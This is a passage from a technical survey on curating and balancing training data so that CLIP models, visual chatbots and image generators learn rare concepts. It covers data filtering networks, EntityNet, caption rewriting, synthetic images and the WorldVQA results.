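A data filtering network (DFN) is a CLIP model trained specifically to select data. *Data Filtering Networks* (2023) reports that a model's accuracy is a poor predictor of its quality as a filter. A model with low ImageNet accuracy can select better training data than a more accurate one if it was trained on a small amount of high-quality data. According to *HyperCLIP* (2024), the DFN used to select one widely used dataset was trained on 357 million human-verified image-text pairs and then on COCO, Flickr30k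 and ImageNet.

Other filters learn directly from test-like data. In *Filter Like You Test* (2025), a scoring model gives each pair in a batch a weight, and a second CLIP model takes a training step on the weighted batch. The method then updates the scoring model to reduce that CLIP model's loss on data from the target task. Pairs that help with the target task get higher weights, so examples of a rare concept get higher weights only if they help with that task.

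*InfCLIP* (2026) gives examples of such scores with ImageNet as the target. Its highest-scoring pairs from CC-3M have detailed, accurate captions and show animals, vehicles, food and other subjects that ImageNet covers. Its lowest-scoring pairs often have generic or mismatched captions, but they also tend to show things outside ImageNet. The score therefore reflects both caption quality and similarity to ImageNet's subjects, so a well-captioned photo of an unusual object can score lower because of its subject. Gadre and colleagues saw a similar effect with a cruder filter, which kept only English captions that contain an ImageNet class name. After 1.28 billion training samples, the filter had raised ImageNet accuracy from 45.9% to 56.1% but lowered retrieval from 41.9% to 35.2%.

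Even so, the available tests suggest that filtering helps rare concepts on average. A ViT-H/14 trained on data from a filtering network did better on Let It Wag! than Google's model with the same ImageNet accuracy, and keeping only the best-matching 30% of DataConcept doubled accuracy on that test. There is a similar result for species. With equal training, a ViT-B/16 reached 35.1% on the bird test when it learned from 1.28 billion unfiltered DataComp pairs and 48.1% when it learned from the 140 million that passed the filters. (ImageNet has dozens of bird classes, so the image filter may favour birds.)

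These averages are consistent with heavy losses for particular concepts. Removing mismatched captions helps almost every concept, and the benefit can outweigh the loss of some good pairs. But a concept that the filtering model doesn't know loses good pairs without benefiting much, and an average over 290 concepts won't reveal this. A precaution that takes little compute would be to measure the pass rate of every concept and lower the threshold where the rate is unusually low, much as MetaCLIP 2 gives each language its own cap. This would let in some poor pairs, but probably few compared with the whole corpus.

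### Selecting scans by example

A filter can also start from good examples instead of a score. Patsatzi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining*, did this with about 35,000 abdominal CT scans and their radiology reports from two institutions. Their reference set was 5,000 scans from a published, curated collection. For each reference scan, the program finds the few scans in the pool that look most similar and, separately, the few with the most similar reports. It ranks the candidates by each kind of similarity and combines the ranks:

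$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{60+r_{\text{image}}}+\frac{1}{60+r_{\text{report}}}$$

A scan in tenth place on both lists scores 1/70 + 1/70, or 0.029. A scan that is first on the image list but missing from the report list scores 1/61, or 0.016. The program keeps the 4,500 scans with the highest scores.

Patsatzi and colleagues then tested models on 30 findings, such as an enlarged liver. They measured F1, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct.

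| Training data | Scans | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| all scans from the first institution | 15,000 | 0.741 |
| chosen by similarity to the reference set | 4,500 | 0.742 |
| random, from both institutions | 4,500 | 0.648 |
| highest CLIP scores | 4,500 | 0.622 |

Selecting pairs by CLIP score did slightly worse than random selection. One would expect this if the model judges pairs badly in a field it hardly knows, but the test can't show that this was the reason.

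Of the 30 findings, 22 to 23 appeared in a larger share of the selected scans than of the original 15,000, probably because the method picked fewer of the normal scans that fill hospital archives. The correlation between a finding's number of training examples and its F1 was 0.35 for the model trained on all 15,000 scans and −0.16 for the model trained on the selected scans.

That change in correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because with only 30 findings the two 95% confidence intervals overlap. They run from about −0.01 to 0.63 for the first correlation and from −0.49 to 0.21 for the second. Patsatzi and colleagues call the analysis descriptive. The F1 of rare findings also stayed about the same. The practical gain was keeping that performance with 30% of the scans and about a quarter of the computing time, 37 GPU-hours instead of 140.

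When the researchers balanced the reference set by removing scans until no finding had more than a set number of cases, F1 fell to between 0.636 and 0.665. For the ten rarest findings, F1 fell by 8% to 10%. The smaller size of the balanced sets, which had between 211 and 1,326 scans, explains some of the drop, since an unbalanced set of 1,000 reached at most 0.708. The researchers suspect that searching by similarity to a balanced reference set doesn't produce a balanced selection.

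The image filter behind DataComp-1B works in much the same way, with ImageNet as its reference set. In both cases, the reference set largely determines which rare concepts stay in the data. A filter whose reference set includes photos of wormsnakes and grebes might keep pairs that a CLIP-score filter would reject, provided the encoder can distinguish a grebe from a duck.

### Searching for images by name

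No filter can recover photos that the crawl never collected. Ging, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training*, built a dataset by listing things first and then searching for pictures of them. Their list came mainly from Wikidata, a knowledge graph, which is a database of entities and the relations between them. The dataset, EntityNet, took four steps:

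1. Choose 21 broad categories, such as "animal", "food" and "building", and collect every entity that Wikidata places under them. Remove obscure entities and, with the help of a language model, those that nobody could photograph.
2. Have language models combine the most popular entities with attributes, which gives searches such as "wolf in the snow" and "porous rock".
3. Send the names, their synonyms and the combinations to an image search engine, with a category added for ambiguous names ("jaguar animal").
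4. Download the images with their alt-text, then remove duplicates and anything that also appears in the test sets.

The 416,000 searches returned 33 million images and cost about $10,000. The search engine was the only check that the images matched their names. During training, each image appeared with its alt-text half the time and otherwise with text from the search or the knowledge graph, such as a synonym or a short description.

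This process balances concepts largely as a side effect, because each request to the main search engine returned at most 150 images, whether the name was famous or obscure. The searches for living things by name alone found about 9 million images for 63,000 entities, or roughly 140 each. By comparison, the median Let It Wag! concept has fewer than 100 matched pairs in LAION-400M, a corpus twelve times the size of EntityNet.

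The next table compares models on ImageNet, on retrieval, on 200 bird species and on iNaturalist, a test with 10,000 species of animals, plants and fungi. Training compute is relative to the EntityNet model:

| Model and data | Images | Compute | ImageNet | Retrieval | Birds | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, EntityNet | 33 million | 1 | 66.2% | 39.8% | 85.3% | 32.0% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 400 million | 22 | 68.3% | 52.1% | 56.1% | 9.2% |
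| ViT-B/16, DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion | 22 | 73.5% | 57.4% | 79.0% | 15.3% |
| ViT-H/14, DFN-5B | 5 billion | 616 | 83.4% | 68.7% | 88.1% | 25.1% |

On iNaturalist, the EntityNet model beat a much larger one that used over 600 times the compute and 150 times the images. Ging and colleagues also showed that accuracy on such tests depended on EntityNet's images of living things. When they trained a ViT-B/32 without those images, its accuracy fell from 26.1% to 0.8% on iNaturalist and from 79.5% to 6.2% on birds. Training was also about 30% shorter, but that can't account for such a large drop.

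They also tested the models on photos of 400 rare species whose names they had removed from the searches. The ViT-B/16 recognised 47.1% of the photos, while BioCLIP, a biology model trained starting from OpenAI's CLIP, recognised 38.1%. A model can therefore learn something useful about an unseen rare species from its relatives. This test doesn't measure how much adding photos of the rare species would help, because the researchers had left them out.

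EntityNet measures an entity's popularity by the number of Wikimedia pages linked to it (216 for the tiger, 51 for a chest) and drops everything below a cut-off, so the rarest entities are missing. Its attribute searches covered only popular entities, because the search engines ignored the attributes of rare ones and often struggled to find the rare ones at all. Models trained on EntityNet are also poor at image-text retrieval, because searching for a name mostly returns clean pictures of a single object, which provide little practice in matching longer descriptions to busy scenes.

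An existing model can learn from the new images too, but the mix matters. Ging and colleagues started with the ViT-B/16 trained on DataComp-1B and trained it further:

| Extra training | iNaturalist | Birds | ImageNet | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15.3% | 79.0% | 73.5% | 57.4% |
| all of EntityNet | 34.9% | 86.5% | 73.5% | 52.2% |
| living things only | 42.7% | 90.3% | 51.4% | 34.8% |

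Using only the images of living things produced the best species model but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 22 points. Using the whole dataset preserved ImageNet accuracy and more than doubled the original score on iNaturalist. Ordinary collections can also help. When Gadre and colleagues added 109 million pairs from other sources, less than 1% of the size of the original pool, to their CLIP-filtered data, ImageNet accuracy rose by up to 1.2 points.

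### Retrieving pairs for weak classes

When the list of classes is known, extra training can be much smaller. Parashar and colleagues' method, REAL (retrieval-augmented learning), searches the captions of the model's own pretraining data for every common synonym of each class and selects a small set of images balanced across the classes. It then trains a linear classifier, a single layer of weights, on the images' embeddings and leaves the encoders unchanged. REAL was more accurate than the best earlier zero-shot method and used 400 times less storage and 10,000 times less training time.

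REAL is inexpensive because it uses only photos already in the corpus. If the corpus has 30 usable pictures of night snakes, a balanced training set must either limit every class to 30 pictures or repeat the night snake ones. REAL also trains a classifier for only one list of labels, so it doesn't improve search or a chatbot that uses the same encoder. It suits someone who needs to recognise 200 known bird species next week, but it can't replace better pretraining data.

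### Rewriting captions

Many rare objects appear in the images but not in the text, because alt-text seldom names everything in a photo. For DataConcept, Ghosh and colleagues gave a vision-language model the concepts detected in each image and had it write a new caption that uses them. With uniform sampling, the new captions raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ViT-B/32 from 17.3% to 21.7%. Balanced batches with the original alt-text reached 21.9%, so rewriting the captions helped about as much as balancing the batches.

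New captions help most with concepts that the captioning model recognises. Suppose that alt-text names the main object in 30% of photos, whatever the object is, and that the captioning model recognises nearly all dogs, some ocarinas and hardly any wormsnakes. This is how often the model in training would see the right name next to the photo:

| Object | Alt-text only | New captions only | Half of each |
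|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 30% | 95% | 62.5% |
| ocarina | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| wormsnake | 30% | 5% | 17.5% |

A caption such as "a small brown snake on a rock" is correct, but it leaves out the only word that could have taught the model about wormsnakes. In this example, the new captions make dogs easier to learn and wormsnakes harder, even though no image has changed. Giving the captioning model a list of detected concepts reduces the problem, but only for concepts that the tagger and the detector can find. Both miss many of the rarest concepts.

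EntityNet provides some evidence for keeping the original text. A ViT-B/32 trained only on labels from the searches and the knowledge graph recognised 29.7% of the photos of unseen rare species and scored 13.5% on retrieval, while one trained on an equal mix of labels and alt-text recognised 42.7% and scored 37.2%. The comparison is loose because these labels are shorter than machine-written captions. It seems sensible to keep any alt-text that contains a rare name and rewrite only the rest.

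### Generating images

Image generators can in principle supply any number of examples of any concept. SynthCLIP, which produced the SynthCI-30M dataset, trained CLIP models entirely on captions from a language model and images from Stable Diffusion. *PolyGen* (Brusini, Sbrolli et al., 2026) refined this approach. A language model writes each caption about a concept from MetaCLIP's word list, and MetaCLIP's cap then thins out the captions about common concepts, which balances the data before any images are made. Four different generators then each generate an image for each remaining caption.

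Using several generators helps because each has its own weakness. When Brusini and colleagues compared them, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced varied pictures that often missed details of the caption, while newer models such as SDXL-Turbo matched the caption better but produced similar pictures each time. A model would learn little more from a thousand nearly identical pictures of ocarinas than from ten. A model trained on images from a single generator may also pick up that generator's typical textures, which real photos don't have.

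With 500,000 training images in every run, PolyGen scored 19.0% higher than SynthCLIP on a combined measure of classification and retrieval. Most of that gain came from drawing several pictures of each caption rather than from mixing generators, since drawing four with Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone gave a 14.1% gain. The models are very weak, partly because the dataset is tiny. PolyGen's top five guesses included the correct ImageNet class for 9.9% of photos, compared with 8.2% for SynthCLIP.

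Because the total number of pictures is fixed, using four per caption also cuts the number of captions from 500,000 to 125,000. Brusini and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces coverage of different concepts, but they did not test rare concepts separately.

Image generators draw rare concepts correctly less often than common ones. Suppose a corpus has 100 real photos of a rare finch, and we add 1,000 images from a generator that draws the bird correctly 40% of the time. The corpus then has 500 correct pictures and 600 wrong ones, which probably show a more common finch. A model trained on this corpus would learn to attach the rare name to the common bird, which is worse than not knowing the name.

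Filtering the pictures by CLIP score won't reliably catch these mistakes, because CLIP is weak on the same birds. Brusini and colleagues used CLIP scores to measure how well each generator follows its captions, so their comparison can miss the same mistakes. They also found that generated pictures often fail to show a small change in the caption, and one of their training losses omits comparisons that depend on such changes. Having people check the pictures would solve the problem, but obscure species would require experts.

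### Cost, coverage and risk

| Approach | Cost | Concepts it can help | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| lower filter thresholds for rare concepts | very low if the unfiltered pool still exists | those in the original crawl | more mismatched captions |
| search by name | about $300 in search fees per million images kept | those a search engine can find | wrong images for obscure names, little practice with busy scenes |
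| rewritten captions | one run of a captioning model per image | those visible in existing images | rare names replaced by general ones |
| generated images | one run of an image generator per picture | any that the generator can draw | the wrong object under a rare name |

For a rare species or a particular aircraft, searching is the best of the four options. It has the strongest evidence, and real photos show the small details that separate one finch from another, which generators tend to get wrong. At EntityNet's average price, 150 photos for each of the 290 Let It Wag! concepts would cost only about $13 in search fees, although someone would still have to check that the photos of the most obscure concepts are right.

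Generated images make more sense for common objects in combinations that people rarely photograph. A generator has been trained on millions of images of pianos and toothbrushes, so it can probably draw a toothbrush on a piano well enough to be useful. Even an extensive web search would find few such photos.

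## Balanced training data for visual chatbots and image generators

Most of the measured gains from balancing are in classification and retrieval, where a model only has to compare embeddings. Visual chatbots and image generators have to produce text or images instead. They learn from the same skewed web data, so balancing ought to help them too, but researchers have run far fewer controlled experiments on them.

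### Where a skew enters a chatbot

In a visual chatbot such as LLaVA, a small network called an adapter connects the image encoder to the language model. Developers usually start with a pretrained encoder and a pretrained language model and first train only the adapter, on image-caption pairs with a request such as "Describe this image" (Lee and Hwang, *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, 2026). They then train on instruction data, meaning questions and answers about images. Large projects add a long stage in which the whole model learns from web data. For Seed1.5-VL, ByteDance trained the encoder on 4.8 billion image-text pairs and then the combined model on 3 trillion tokens, the small pieces into which a model divides text and images (*Seed1.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). A skew can therefore come from the encoder's data, the web data for the combined model, or the instruction data.

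Ghosh and colleagues tested the encoder's role in this by building two LLaVA chatbots with the same language model and instruction data. One used an encoder trained with uniform sampling, and the other used an encoder trained on the concept-balanced batches of CABS-DM.

| Test | Uniform sampling | CABS-DM |
|---|---|---|
| questions about scenes (GQA) | 22.7 | 37.8 |
| yes/no questions (MME), reasoning | 138 | 253 |
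| yes/no questions (MME), perception | 410 | 725 |
| captions (NoCaps) | 12.8 | 15.1 |
| captions (Flickr) | 11.4 | 13.2 |

The chatbot with the balanced encoder did better on every test, but both chatbots are very weak. Both score below random guessing on MME, which would earn about 300 points on the reasoning questions and 750 on the perception questions, probably because they often failed to give a plain yes or no. None of the tests measures rare objects separately, and CABS-DM's encoder was also better at recognising ordinary ImageNet photos, so the experiment mainly shows that a better encoder makes a better chatbot.

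### Balancing 85 million images by embedding

The developers of *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* balanced the images on which the whole chatbot trains. They drew on eight collections, and some of these have poor captions or none, so they could not search captions for words as MetaCLIP does. They kept MetaCLIP's list of 500,000 entries and matched it to the images directly:

1. Embed every image and every entry on the list with a pretrained MetaCLIP model.
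2. Assign each image the K entries whose embeddings are closest to its own.
3. Count the images assigned to each entry, and weight each image by the inverse of its entries' counts.
4. Draw images with probabilities proportional to their weights, until there are 85 million.
5. Have a captioning model describe the images, which gave 65 million English and 20 million Chinese pairs after filtering.

Suppose K is 2 and an image's weight is the sum of the two inverses. The counts here are invented:

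| Photo | Assigned entries | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| dog on a lawn | "dog" (1,000,000), "grass" (500,000) | 0.000003 |
| ocarina on a table | "ocarina" (1,000), "table" (1,000,000) | 0.001001 |

The program is about 330 times as likely to draw the ocarina photo. Every entry has the same total weight, since a million dog photos at one millionth each add up to one, and so do a thousand ocarina photos at one thousandth each. With 85 million draws, each of the 500,000 entries contributes about 170. Common entries still get far more, as they do under MetaCLIP's cap.

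This method always assigns K entries, even if none fits. Like cluster sampling, it also gives too little weight to rare things that the encoder mistakes for common ones.

To test the balancing, the developers trained one chatbot on 2 million balanced images and another on 2 million randomly chosen ones, then trained both on the same instruction data. The balanced version scored higher on 25 of 27 benchmarks. This is encouraging, but all 27 comparisons involve the same two models, so they are much weaker evidence than 27 separate experiments would be. The benchmarks cover general questions, charts, documents, mathematics and counting, and none focuses on rare objects.

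Balancing may also have changed the mix of sources the images came from. Obelics, a collection of web pages with their pictures, covers the widest range of concepts of the eight sources, while ImageNet-21K and SA-1B cover fewer concepts with more images per concept. Inverse-frequency weights would presumably favour Obelics, whose images may be better training material for other reasons. The developers found separately that increasing the number of images from 4 million to 85 million improved the chatbot on every benchmark they checked. It is still unknown how much balancing adds at 85 million images, which is more than 40 times as many as in the balancing test.

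### Common and rare species

*Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* has the clearest experiment on how chatbots learn to recognize rare things. ByteDance's researchers trained a small version of their chatbot on three different selections from BioTrove, a collection of 161.9 million photos of 366,600 species. Each run used 12 billion tokens. They asked the models to name the species in photos without a list of options, and a language model graded the answers.

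| Selection | Photos | Passes | Common species | Rare species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 46 million | 1 | 78.9% | 10.5% |
| at most 1,000 per species | 46 million | 1 | 79.2% | 44.9% |
| at most 100 per species | 15 million | 3 | 60.3% | 89.4% |

Suppose one species has 10,000 photos and another has 20. The random selection contains 28% of the collection, so the model trains on about 2,800 photos of the common species and 6 of the rare one. If the caps keep every photo of a species below the limit, the model trains on 1,000 and 20 photos with the cap of 1,000. With the cap of 100, it trains on 100 and 20 different photos, each three times.

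The model's performance on common species did not drop when it saw 1,000 photos of each instead of several thousand, but it fell 19 points when the model saw only 100 different photos of each. The researchers conclude that a model needs varied examples of common things and enough repetition of rare ones.

The 89% for rare species is surprisingly high, well above the score for common species in the same run. Some of it may come from remembering particular photos. If photos of the same animal are in both the training and test data, a model could identify the species without having learned much about it.

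The choice of cap also depends on what people ask. The researchers average the two test scores, which puts the cap of 100 ahead, 74.9% to 62.0%, but this counts half of all questions as being about rare species. By the table's figures, the cap of 1,000 is better when rare species make up less than about 30% of questions. That is probably true of a general chatbot, though not of a tool made for field biologists.

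For the actual training data, ByteDance used a coarser rule. An earlier version of the chatbot labelled each image-text pair with a subject area, such as landmarks, food or biology, and with any named entities, such as a species or a brand. The developers then duplicated the alt-text examples in areas with less than half the average number of pairs. If the average area had 100 million pairs and biology had 40 million, biology would end up with 80 million, while an area with 60 million would not change.

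Duplicating a whole area raises its share but leaves the skew inside it. Dogs and grebes would both double, so dogs would still outnumber grebes by the same ratio. The species experiment tested caps on single species, so it supports this rule only indirectly. Other developers may do something more precise, but this is hard to check because, as *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* notes, the makers of the strongest models publish neither their training data nor their code.

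### Rare objects in instruction data

Instruction datasets are much smaller. LLaVA-1.5 uses about 665,000 examples, and many of the questions can be answered without looking at the picture. Lee and Hwang developed a filter that removes such examples. It measures how much the image helps the model predict the answer:

$$\text{gain}=\mathcal{L}(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})-\mathcal{L}(\text{answer}\mid\text{question, image})$$

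Here 𝓛 is the model's loss averaged over the words of the answer, and a blurred image replaces the missing image. In LLaVA's data, "white" had a gain of 3.59 and "the" a gain of 0.03. Lee and Hwang kept the 70% of image examples with the highest gain and trained only on the words in those examples that passed the same cut-off. On a test for invented content, the error rate of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 fell from 71.3% to 62.8%.

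The filter kept 63.0% of the examples for the most common fifth of COCO object categories, 65.8% for the middle three-fifths and 66.1% for the rarest fifth, so it did not disproportionately remove rare objects, as a filter like this easily could. The share it kept varied far more by task. It kept 98.4% of the examples in one set of questions about text in images, but only 44.2% of those in GQA, where the wording often reveals the answer.

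This result is reassuring only for moderately rare objects. COCO has 80 categories, so the rarest fifth is 16 kinds of everyday object, such as toasters. When a model has never learned to recognise an object, the picture barely changes its prediction, so the gain is close to zero. An example with that gain would just pass the 7-billion-parameter model's cut-off of −0.021, but it would fall below the 13-billion-parameter model's cut-off of 0.046 and be removed.

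The filter also barely reduces the existing skew, since rare categories gain only about 5% relative to common ones. Developers who balance instruction data tend to balance types of task. For instance, the 22 million instruction examples for *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* cover areas such as captions, charts, science and counting in planned proportions, but those proportions do not control which objects appear in the examples.

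### How many images a generator needs

The quality of generated images rises roughly with the logarithm of a concept's frequency, but a developer can't work out from that trend how many photos of a rare thing to add. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated the number for faces and art styles in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, an earlier version of *How Many Images Does It Take?*. They could have measured it directly by retraining a generator with different numbers of images of one person, but they expected that to cost about $10 million for a single concept.

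They instead compared many people and styles within existing Stable Diffusion models. For each of four sets, they took 400 names and counted the training images that show each named person or style. They used a recognition model as well as a caption search, because only about 60% of the images whose captions contained a name showed the person or style. They generated 1,000 pictures per name and measured how closely these resembled the training images. They then sorted the names by count and used a statistical procedure to find the count at which the resemblance first jumps.

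| Names | Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| celebrities | 364 images | 527 images |
| politicians | 234 | 369 |
| classical art styles | 112 | 185 |
| modern art styles | 198 | 241 |

Fifteen people also rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, and their judgements of whether a likeness was recognisable agreed with the threshold in 82.5% of cases. The thresholds come from comparing different people with different image counts, so they show how many images a recognisable likeness typically needs, but a particular face may need more or fewer.

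Version 2.1 was trained on 5.85 billion pairs and the older versions on 2.3 billion. The threshold was 527 images for version 2.1, or about 0.09 per million, and 364 for the older versions, or about 0.16 per million, so neither a fixed number of images nor a fixed share of the data explains the thresholds. Verma and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the text encoders, which differ between version 2.1 and the older versions.

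It also matters whether a face appears alone. Politicians appear alone in about twice as many photos as celebrities do, which may be why they need fewer images. One celebrity has 706 images, well above the threshold of 364, but appears alone in only 6 of them. Stable Diffusion draws her badly, presumably because it can't match her name to the right face among several. For a rare object, a few hundred clear photos of the object alone may therefore be more useful to an image generator than a larger number of crowded scenes, whereas retrieval models need the opposite.

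Different names for the same thing distort these counts as well. The actress Thandiwe Newton seems to have only 172 images, but Stable Diffusion draws her well, because another 12,177 images use the spelling "Thandie". A developer who relies on the lower figure would collect photos that the generator doesn't need.

Verma and colleagues wanted the thresholds for use in disputes over copyright and privacy, and both concerns are reasons not to balance everything. A developer who collected more than a few hundred images for every rare name would probably also teach the generator to imitate little-known painters and other people without their consent.

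Better use of an existing image generator can make up for some missing training images. Diffusion models start from random noise, and the choice of noise affects whether a rare object comes out right. *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models* (2023) presents SeedSelect, which uses a few real photos of the object to find suitable starting noise. One test added generated images to ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with 5 to 1,280 photos per class. The paper points out that a class with few photos there may be common in LAION-2B, the generator's training data, so this test measures how well generated images replace missing photos more than how well SeedSelect handles objects the generator has rarely seen.

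### Current tests of rare visual knowledge

In 2024, Parashar and colleagues found that even GPT-4 Vision, one of the strongest chatbots of the time, had difficulty with rare concepts. The most thorough test since then is *WorldVQA* (2026), by Zhou, Shao and colleagues from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its 3,500 questions ask for the name of a thing in a picture, from famous landmarks to obscure species and handicrafts. Answers must be specific, so "dog" is wrong for a Bichon Frise. The researchers left out pictures with text that gives the answer away and replaced near-copies of images in LAION and Common Crawl.

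The scores below combine how often a model answers with how often its answers are right, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Model | All | Nature | Culture | Brands | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.5 | 45.1 | 47.2 | 52.4 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.8 | 40.6 | 43.0 | 52.6 | 64.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.5 | 32.5 | 34.1 | 47.6 | 54.9 |
| Seed 1.5 Vision Pro | 35.2 | 41.4 | 33.4 | 32.3 | 43.7 |
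| GPT-5.2 | 28.7 | 24.3 | 26.7 | 39.1 | 40.8 |

These models date from January 2026 or earlier, and most have newer successors. The scores are low partly because Zhou and colleagues discarded every question that five leading models all answered correctly, then removed some of the other easy ones. The ranking also needs some caution, because Moonshot makes Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro checked whether the pictures were clear enough to use.

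Zhou and colleagues attribute the high scores on brands and sports to the abundance of these topics in web data, and describe nature and culture as weak areas. Their results support this description for culture, where all 16 models scored below their own average, but are less clear for nature, where half of the models scored above their average.

Nature was one of the best areas for ByteDance's model, and brands were its worst. On nature it beat Kimi K2.5, which was far ahead of it overall. ByteDance also duplicated alt-texts from under-represented areas, and biology was among the areas it labelled. The strong result on nature is what one would expect if the duplication worked, but this is only one model, and its training data may be unusual in other ways.

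Chatbots rarely warn users when they are guessing. According to The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent*, Gemini 3 Pro reported confidence of 95% or higher on more than 85% of the questions, although it got fewer than half of them right.

*WorldBench* (2026) covers a similarly wide range, with 2,000 questions and a picture for each concept in a large list. Its developers chose questions that leading models got wrong, so it is useful for comparing later models but not for estimating how common such failures are.

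A chatbot can give a wrong answer about a rare thing because it doesn't recognise the thing or because it lacks the fact asked for. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim et al., 2026) separated these causes in four recent models that reason before they answer, using questions that asked for facts about something shown only in a picture. In 76.3% of the wrong answers, the model had mistaken the thing for something else, and naming it in the question fixed 84.9% of these. About 65% of all the errors would therefore disappear if the models recognised what was in the picture. This makes it more promising to add rare examples to the image side of the training data, since the language model often already has the facts.

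Some of these failures are not caused by missing examples. Min and colleagues took pictures that a model identified correctly in only some attempts, and added a distinguishing detail to the reasoning from a failed attempt, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting. This raised accuracy by 13.3 points, while adding a general description of the picture raised it by only 2.1. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B to look for such details, and its accuracy on the English questions in WorldVQA rose from 20.5% to 22.3%. Because this training did not teach the model to recognise new things, the small gain suggests that most of the remaining errors involve things it never learned to recognise.
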